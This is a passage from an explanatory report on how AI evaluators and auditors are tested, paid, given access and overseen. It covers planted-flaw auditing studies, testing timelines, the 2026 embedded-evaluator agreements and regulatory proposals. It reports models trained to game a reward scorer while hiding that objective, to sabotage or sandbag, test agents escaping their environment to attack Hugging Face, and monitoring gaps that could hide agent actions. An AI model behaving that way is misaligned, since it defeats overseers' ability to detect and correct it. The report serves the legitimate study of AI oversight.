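A larger penalty could make up for the delay, but after ten years it would have to be about $259 million. No small non-profit evaluator could pay that. Individuals may care even less about late punishment than their employers do. The big rating agencies paid their largest penalties eight to ten years after the mortgage crisis began, and by then the employees who had approved the ratings could have left.

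Delay also harms honest auditors, because an evaluator that never hears about its mistakes has no reason to change its methods.

### Tests with known answers

Where real failures are rare or slow to appear, an overseer can test auditors on cases to which it already knows the answer. Outside organisations routinely check medical laboratories in a similar way, through proficiency tests. They send laboratories specimens without revealing the contents, then compare the results with the correct values or with those of other laboratories. *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services* reports that a 1988 law requires American clinical laboratories to take part if they perform any tests beyond certain simple ones.

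Laboratories that take these tests repeatedly tend to improve. *Benefits of a Pharmacology Antimalarial Reference Standard and Proficiency Testing Program* describes a scheme that scored laboratories' measurements of antimalarial drugs by their distance from the expected value. The scores fell by 41% between the first round and the last. Two laboratories were satisfactory from the start, and nearly all the others improved substantially. *The Italian External Quality Assessment Program for Cystic Fibrosis Sweat Chloride Test* also found significant improvement among eleven laboratories that stayed in a testing scheme for cystic fibrosis diagnosis.

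Neither result comes from a controlled experiment. The laboratories might have improved anyway, and those that left the Italian scheme may have been worse than those that stayed. The organisers also advised laboratories on correcting their errors, so some of the benefit may have come from the advice rather than the scores.

Laboratories can also take more care than usual when they know they are being tested. Hansen, Caudill and Boone's 1985 paper *Crisis in Drug Testing* describes a test in which 13 American laboratories received prepared urine samples disguised as patients' samples. For several drugs, at least one laboratory missed every sample that contained the drug. The paper concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

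Covert cases may help even conscientious inspectors, because people tend to overlook things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again.

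The other option is to repeat part of a real audit, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did within a couple of weeks. *External Quality Assessment Program for Next-Generation Sequencing-Based HIV Drug Resistance Testing* lists this kind of retesting, proficiency tests and site visits as the three main outside checks on laboratories. A repeat audit uses a real case, so realism is not a concern. But if both auditors tend to miss the same problem, only a test with a known answer would expose it.

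### Models with planted flaws

AI researchers can create a known answer by training a flaw into a model and asking auditors to find it. For their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to get high scores from the automated scorer that grades answers during training, even by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. The model learned about these supposed mistakes from invented documents. One supposed mistake was that the scorer gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it didn't belong. The researchers also trained the model to keep its objective secret.

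Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. One failure is weak evidence that the lack of access was the cause, but at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models had no more access than that team.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors to keep recruiting new ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore used AI agents as auditors. An agent working alone solved the Marks exercise 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings solved it 42% of the time. Both rates may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the exercise to develop the agents.

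In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 56 models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and trained each into four models by different methods. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%.

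The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Across tools, the investigator found an average of 51.3% of flaws in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest. Deeper access seems to help only auditors who know how to use it. Tools for examining a model's internal workings helped on some of the easier models but, on average, made results worse on the harder ones. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to report flaws they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads.

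A good test must also include models without a planted flaw, or an auditor could pass by flagging every model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit on five models, two of them harmless and three trained to sabotage the company's work. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations, identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence got lost among thousands of less serious oddities.

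The saboteurs in that exercise had no training in concealment. In a harder exercise, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of auditors could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities and which were harmless.

All of these exercises are too small to certify an evaluator. An evaluator that found five out of five planted flaws might still have a true detection rate of only 55%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. It would need to find 29 in a row to show with the same confidence that its rate was at least 90%. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) ran a larger test on much simpler medical models. Its AI auditor found the planted flaw in 23 of 24 models, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It missed the smallest of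 the reversed effects that the researchers had planted.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training the model on a single subject, which leaves traces inside it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied these traces in 33 specially trained models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that harmful tendencies that develop gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely through the model and therefore be harder to detect.

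Other side effects make planted flaws harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that showed the same planted habit 71% of the time when prompted on the relevant subject. Training had damaged one of them, and it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A common tool for reading a model's internal state picked up words related to the habit more often in the undamaged model. Across 19 models, the tool worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge. In the Anthropic exercise, even the harmless models misbehaved more than the company's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to identify.

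An evaluator's score on planted flaws is a poor estimate of the share of natural flaws it would find. The score is more useful for comparing evaluators that examined the same models, or for identifying those that miss even obvious flaws. An oversight body could make the test more realistic by asking developers for old versions of models with flaws they discovered late and never made public. These flaws would clearly be natural, but developers may be reluctant to hand the models over, and evaluators might recognise them.

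Whoever runs the tests should also be independent of the developers. A developer that chose the planted flaws could favour an evaluator by choosing flaws that evaluator was good at finding.

### How long evaluators have before a release

Findings also have to reach the developer before it makes its decision. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists testing periods that developers and evaluators had published. miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and checked only some of the entries. The list leaves out the many evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, so its examples may not be typical.

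| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks, the same figure as in AEF-1 for substantially new systems. All the periods in the table are shorter. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release and decided not to give a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Declining was more honest than rushing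 an assessment, but it meant that the public had no formal verdict from Apollo.

Even the longest of these evaluations left the developer little time to respond. METR received an early version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. In six days, a developer could decide to postpone a release or add a filter, but it would struggle to retrain and retest a model.

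Starting earlier gives the developer more time, but the model may change after the evaluator has tested it. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had given it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the final version removes doubt about which model METR tested, but by then a developer can change little without starting the tests again. An evaluator could test an early version thoroughly and then repeat the most important tests on the final one.

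A fixed waiting period would stop developers from shortening tests to meet a launch date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer wait at least 10 days, perhaps rising to 90, before using a new model version internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start when the developer gave an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version. The auditor could later confirm that the version used was the one tested, and could allow early use in an emergency.

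Ten calendar days is still far less than 20 business days. The proposal also leaves the testing to the developer, so an outside evaluator would need a separate right of access to use the waiting period.

### Keeping a verdict up to date

A verdict on one version of a model may be weak evidence about the next. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Opus 4.5. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at their lowest assurance level costs $300,000 to $600,000. A developer that released a model every 73 days and paid for such an audit each time would spend $1.5 million to $3 million a year. Large developers could afford that, but the few qualified evaluators might not be able to keep up.

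Brundage and colleagues would instead match the timing of each check to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run, release or serious incident would trigger a narrower review, and automated monitoring would track changes in how a model behaves in use. However, there is no agreement on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a new review, and small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a review.

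Some assessments are no longer tied to release dates. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Such an assessment can cover models that a company uses internally long before it sells them. Embedded evaluators could also raise a problem while the developer is still training a model.

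Continuous monitoring would also help check the evaluators. If an evaluator reported that a model's safeguards blocked a certain kind of attack, and logs from a month later recorded the attack succeeding, an overseer could ask whether the evaluator had missed the weakness or an update had introduced it. Without a stored copy of the tested version, the evaluator could blame any failure on a later update.

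## What AI evaluators' contracts allowed in 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models and some of the staff. The terms affect how much an evaluator can learn, how much of that the public can read, and what the evaluator would lose by upsetting the developer.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

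METR, which has agreements with both companies, has plenty of money but is short of people. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to mid-August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to an October CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Donors may spread a commitment over several years, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

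METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the new money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In an appeal for donations, she wrote that METR has to compete for staff with AI companies, whose pay has risen steeply.

METR's donors include foundations, the UK AI Security Institute and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR refuses payment from frontier AI companies and cannot accept donations from their employees.

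The same policy covered METR's best-known investigation of the year. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate. METR told CNBC that it was not paid for this work, and METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation among the risk assessments for which it accepts no compensation.

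The other evaluators vary a lot in size and funding sources. Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit that develops tools for studying AI models, are both small. Vals AI is a for-profit company that tests how well models do the work of particular industries. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will expect a return, so unlike METR, it needs paying customers.

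The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government funds, is larger than any of them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart as voluntary. The American institute used its early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, to find two new security flaws. Its staff combined these flaws with a method of hijacking the agent and could take over a session about half the time.

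### From three-week visits to embedded teams

The autumn agreements followed two much smaller trials. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR and Redwood Research then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for a similar exercise, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI laptops that never left the building.

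The two evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

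Publication then became the main dispute in negotiations over longer placements. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that they be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more flexible (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

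OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Access | Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. | Each organisation gets what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs, such as unreleased models, source code, training data or monitoring records. |
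| Contact with staff | Employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, apart from the excluded subjects. | Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. It must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else. |
| Payment | METR takes no fee. | METR takes no fee. OpenAI gives Apollo tools and computing power. Reports mention no fees for the others. |
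| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. | Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. |

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio, on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier will see more and be able to publish without approval. The highest tier adds access like an employee's, and METR is so far the only evaluator on it.

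According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank cannot send its examiners away if it dislikes their conclusions.

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate job:

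- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
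- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI itself uses to check models' behaviour in the later stages of training.
- Goodfire, a company that makes software for studying the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

A narrow assignment can be specific enough for the evaluator to reach a verdict, as Apollo can on each of its four claims. That makes the work more like an audit than a general search for problems would be. But OpenAI agreed to the subjects in advance, so a serious problem that none of the four assignments covers could go unexamined.

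### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. He was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Several safety researchers say the November agreements fall well short of Altman's promise.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would show evaluators what staff were worried about before anyone had prepared an answer. Von Arx also said employees help an evaluator notice what it has missed. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and approves of all four choices, but he too concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment.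 He points out that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, argued that assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

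Ahmad may be right that Apollo can test its four claims with the access it has. That does not answer the complaint, because Altman promised "employee-like" access, not just enough for selected projects. An ordinary employee doesn't need the company's permission to talk to each new colleague. But "employee-like" was never a clear standard. Most employees of a large company cannot see everything either, and METR cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models. The November agreements are only a first phase, so OpenAI could still keep the promise later.

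### How Apollo can report the limits placed on it

Apollo obtained the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can assess them. The evaluators in OpenAI's summer trial did not have this right. Apollo's reports will also list the questions it could not answer.

The rules for information from employees are stricter. Apollo can publish something based on a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the system's logs, if it has access to them, or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If the logs are off limits and OpenAI refuses, Apollo cannot publish what the engineer said, but it can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions.

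There is a reasonable case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But the rule also gives OpenAI some control over evidence that Apollo cannot get elsewhere. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI may limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property.

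The right to disclose a refusal should discourage OpenAI from refusing without good reason, since readers may suspect the worst. This resembles the argument that a missing certificate is informative. The deterrent works only if readers can tell a suspicious refusal from a routine one. If a report listed thirty refusals, most of them about trade secrets, readers would have trouble noticing the important one.

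### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

The clearest example of the value of publication rights is METR's 5 November 2026 report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI systems greatly accelerate the development of their successors, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

METR studied the pace of Anthropic's AI progress from 12 August to 29 October. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training, and internal surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive subjects, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According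 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

The terms of this project let Anthropic redact any information that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz explains that, in return, METR could describe its access, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk.

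Readers can therefore assess some of the conclusions much better than others. The public version includes an estimate that a combined index of test scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, which outsiders can compare with the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported for a narrower set of models. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement that there were no major obstacles for the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that judgement, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detail. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

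Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was warning about. His full statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The second reason is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research would partly defeat the purpose of warning about its speed. But outsiders cannot judge whether each redaction was necessary for that reason, and Anthropic, which benefits from commercial secrecy, decided what to redact.

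A second evaluator could help without making anything public. It could read the same 100 pages and the evidence behind them, then say whether it agreed with METR. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators, but would no longer depend on METR alone. At the time, Anthropic had given no other evaluator comparable access.

METR has publicly criticized Anthropic. It reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's review of the same section in Anthropic's February report had also prompted revisions. METR (2026) published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to change the public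 report accordingly.

These are encouraging signs, but the November findings were a fairly easy test of Anthropic's willingness to accept bad news. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic was also preparing to go public later that month, and rapid progress may attract investors even as it alarms people who worry about safety. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to release would be harder for the company to accept.

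McCandlish also said that this project was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic announced in October. The embedded evaluators' terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, which may be a large improvement, depending on what the categories cover. Much of what METR had studied was information about computing power and training, which Anthropic regards as commercially sensitive.

### Access, shares, jobs and products

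METR takes no fees, but it still needs access. Of the 22 risk assessments and reviews listed in its *Featured Research*, METR carried out 19 in partnership with a company. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR could have continued that kind of work without any developer's consent, but could not have written the November report without it.

Embedded work probably increases this dependence. If Apollo assigns six of its existing staff to OpenAI, that is 30% to 40% of the 15 to 20 people it had at the end of 2025. OpenAI could then disrupt much of Apollo's work by ending the project early, even if it paid Apollo nothing. Anthropic's tiers create a similar incentive, because Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after SecureBio's current review. Anthropic will read that review before it decides,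 though SecureBio may still be honest in it.

Shares in a developer are a simpler problem, since an evaluator can sell them. Barnes, who once worked at OpenAI, sold all her shares in the company to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. When she left OpenAI, she also signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. Lawyers have since advised her that it is unlikely to be enforceable. Few readers of an evaluation would know to ask about such promises, so evaluators should disclose them along with their shares.

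Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic says its evaluators should be independent and should not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic justified this by saying that the work was important and urgent, and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture could also lose its other business with Anthropic, much as Arthur Andersen could have lost its consulting work for Enron.

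Evaluators' staff may also hope to work for the companies they evaluate. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the journalist Hashim writes that AI companies have been hiring the outside experts best placed to criticise them, and compares this with officials who move between a regulator and the industry it regulates. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. Access to unreleased models may attract experts even more than the pay does.

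Developers have the opposite worry, that an embedded evaluator will leave for a competitor and take secrets along. A cooling-off period would address both concerns, but it would also make evaluators' jobs less attractive when METR already cannot hire enough people.

Goodfire's case is different because it sells the kind of software it will use at OpenAI. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like ordinary contract work. Much of the assignment seems close to what ISO would call first-party work. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reason to rely on the result than an independent assessment would.

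The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Turning down that much money suggests some commitment to independence. But Goodfire may become a possible acquisition again, and its owners would then have a large financial interest in good relations with the potential buyer.

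### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators can learn little from employees who are afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

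An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different reason, saying the three had been dismissed for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". The company disputed that it was turning away from outside scrutiny, and said it was finalising contracts with evaluators and remained committed to embedding them.

The two accounts may describe the same events, since an employee who gave an evaluator a confidential document without permission might have broken company policy and also helped the evaluator do its job. Whether OpenAI acted fairly would depend on what the employees shared, what they had permission to share, and how the company had treated similar breaches. The public statements do not settle these questions. Both sides also have a stake in how people see the dispute, because OpenAI needs evaluators to trust it and the former employees want to defend their conduct.

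The dismissals could discourage other employees, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Formosa Deportiva reports this as his account of what they told him, and no staff survey shows how common the fear is. The November agreements tell approved employees that they may talk to Apollo, but anyone else who approaches Apollo can expect OpenAI to find out, because Apollo must involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive.

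The employees who supply evaluators with information depend on the company for their careers, as Boeing's in-house inspectors do. The private interviews METR proposed in October would help, and so would a written promise not to punish anyone for answering an evaluator's questions.

### When the evaluators make mistakes

Evaluators can also cause harm. In the most serious known example, the security testing company Irregular set up a test incorrectly, which gave OpenAI's models access to the public internet. Tests of hacking ability ask a model to attack a target, so a model that can reach real computers may attack them instead.

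OpenAI had worked with Irregular for some time and had named the company, then called Pattern Labs, among its outside testers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). When the test went wrong, OpenAI published an account of it. The two companies shared responsibility, since Irregular had set up the test and OpenAI had chosen Irregular and supplied the models. Because AI evaluators have no equivalent of the PCAOB, Irregular's main penalty would be losing customers, and the customers best placed to judge its competence are the developers.

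Problems like this led METR to check its own evaluations. In August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of AI agents hacking outsiders during these evaluations, and promised a fuller update. This self-check deserves the same caution as a developer's report on itself.

METR also disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense. Attackers later probed the internet-facing parts of its network. METR and its security consultants believe that nobody obtained sensitive information either time. The risk grows as evaluators learn more of their clients' secrets, and an organisation with fewer than 50 staff will find it hard to match the security of a company such as Anthropic. OpenAI's rule in the summer that laptops could not leave the building inconvenienced the researchers but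 was sensible protection against this kind of theft.

### What the first contracts can prove

The agreements have weakened the argument that developers cannot give evaluators deep access without losing control of their secrets. METR saw some of Anthropic's most sensitive data for 11 weeks and published a useful report, and no leak from that work is publicly known. The terms also improved quickly. In August, evaluators at OpenAI could not independently disclose redactions, but by November Apollo had gained the right to explain how redactions affected its findings.

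The reason the terms improved is much less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI were both under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and both had made public promises. They may offer less once the attention fades. They also mostly chose organisations they already knew, and companies that have not invited evaluators in may be hiding more. Their experience is therefore weak evidence about how voluntary access would work across the industry.

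The contracts also cannot show whether the evaluators are good at finding problems. If Apollo reports that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers, the models may not have tried, or Apollo may have missed the attempts. Testing Apollo on models with planted flaws would help distinguish these possibilities, but would require OpenAI's cooperation or a separate set of models.

The most informative event would be a finding that cost a developer a lot of money, such as evidence that it should delay an important release. Outsiders could then see whether the company redacted the evidence, delayed the release, and invited the same evaluator back on terms at least as good. They would learn much less from a renewal after a mild report, because the developer would have had no reason to refuse.

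## Proposals for who should choose and pay AI auditors

Anthropic and OpenAI picked their own evaluators in 2026 and were free not to invite them back. Several proposals would give that choice to someone else, such as an insurer, a common fund or the government. Others would let developers keep choosing, but only among auditors that a government licenses or an oversight body inspects.

### Licensed private regulators

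Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published their idea of "regulatory markets" in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments should require AI developers to buy oversight from private regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Developers could choose among these regulators and switch between them. The government could also authorise private regulators to fine the developers they oversee, which would give these regulators more power than auditors have.

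Hadfield and Clark describe how this might work for biological weapons:

1. The government announces a date by which developers of frontier models must hire a licensed testing company.
2. A group of experts assesses companies that apply for a licence. Their tests must justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make such weapons.
3. Developers choose a licensed company and pay it to test their models.
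4. The experts keep reassessing the licensed companies, often at first, and make the requirements more specific as they learn more.

Under the proposal, elected governments would decide how much risk to accept, and private regulators would compete to find the best way of keeping to that limit. The argument for this division is that officials know too little about AI to write good technical rules and cannot revise them fast enough, and that voters have no say over how industry experts, who can write such rules, weigh safety against other goals. A developer could also use one regulator in several countries, even if each country set its own limit.

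Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence is supposed to set the level of safety they must deliver. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing when a regulator falls short. For self-driving cars, the government could compare the accident rates of the cars each regulator oversees. Counting biological attacks would not work, because they are so rare that a bad regulator might have as clean a record as a good one. The experts would instead have to examine the regulators' methods or test the regulators on models with planted flaws.

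Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that a market with only two or three developers could not support several competing regulators. Competing regulators may therefore suit ordinary AI products better than frontier models. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI* gives an early example from Canada, where the telecoms company TELUS worked with Armilla AI on an outside evaluation of its customer service tool.

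### Why a bonus for catching unsafe companies can fail

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) recommends "vigilant incentives", in which a government pays every private regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company. In the paper's model, paying a bonus for each unsafe company caught fails to make regulators thorough, and so does paying every regulator the same amount.

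In the model, a regulator first chooses between thorough and superficial testing. AI companies see this choice and then decide whether to spend money on safety. Over time, regulators and companies copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the main example, thorough testing costs one unit more than superficial testing, and the government's payment is 1.2 units. Thorough testing catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while superficial testing never does. The table treats one unit as $1 million and shows what a regulator earns for each company it oversees.

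| Government's payment | Companies always careful | Companies always careless | Companies careful only under a thorough regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | Thorough: $0.2m; superficial: $1.2m | Thorough: $0.2m; superficial: $1.2m | Thorough: $0.2m; superficial: $1.2m |
| Bonus for each unsafe company caught | Thorough: −$1m; superficial: $0 | Thorough: −$0.28m; superficial: $0 | Thorough: −$1m; superficial: $0 |
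| Vigilant incentive | Thorough: $0.2m; superficial: $1.2m | Thorough: −$0.57m; superficial: $0 | Thorough: $0.2m; superficial: $0 |

With a flat payment, a regulator gets the same money whether it tests thoroughly or superficially, and superficial testing saves it $1 million. A bonus above about $1.7 million would make thorough testing profitable while companies were careless. But companies would respond by becoming careful, and the regulator would then have nobody to catch and lose $1 million. It would go back to superficial testing, and the companies would become careless again.

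The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterring misconduct, even when there is none to catch. It works in the last column because companies take advantage of a superficial regulator's weak tests, and the regulator loses its payment. The effect isn't permanent, because if companies become careful whatever the regulator does, superficial testing earns $1 million more than thorough testing, and regulators can grow complacent.

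This seems to contradict the game in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, where doubling the auditor's reward for catching violations halved the violation rate. The results differ because companies in Bova and colleagues' model can see how thorough the regulator is before they decide how to behave, and a bonus works better when companies have to guess. AI developers control evaluators' access and can often see how much testing evaluators do, so a bonus would probably be a poor choice for frontier AI. Bova and colleagues also point out that a bonus would tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent failures.

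The vigilant incentive depends on someone discovering what the regulator missed, and the model assumes that the government always does. If the government discovered only one missed company in five, a superficial regulator would keep its payment 80% of the time. Thorough testing would then be more profitable only if the payment were above $5 million, instead of $1 million. Back-checks would be one way to find more of the misses.

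The model also pairs companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose their own, so it is more informative about how to pay regulators than about who should choose them. Bova and colleagues expect that developers in a real market would probably pay more to regulators they thought would favour them.

### Whether licensed verifiers would compete on leniency

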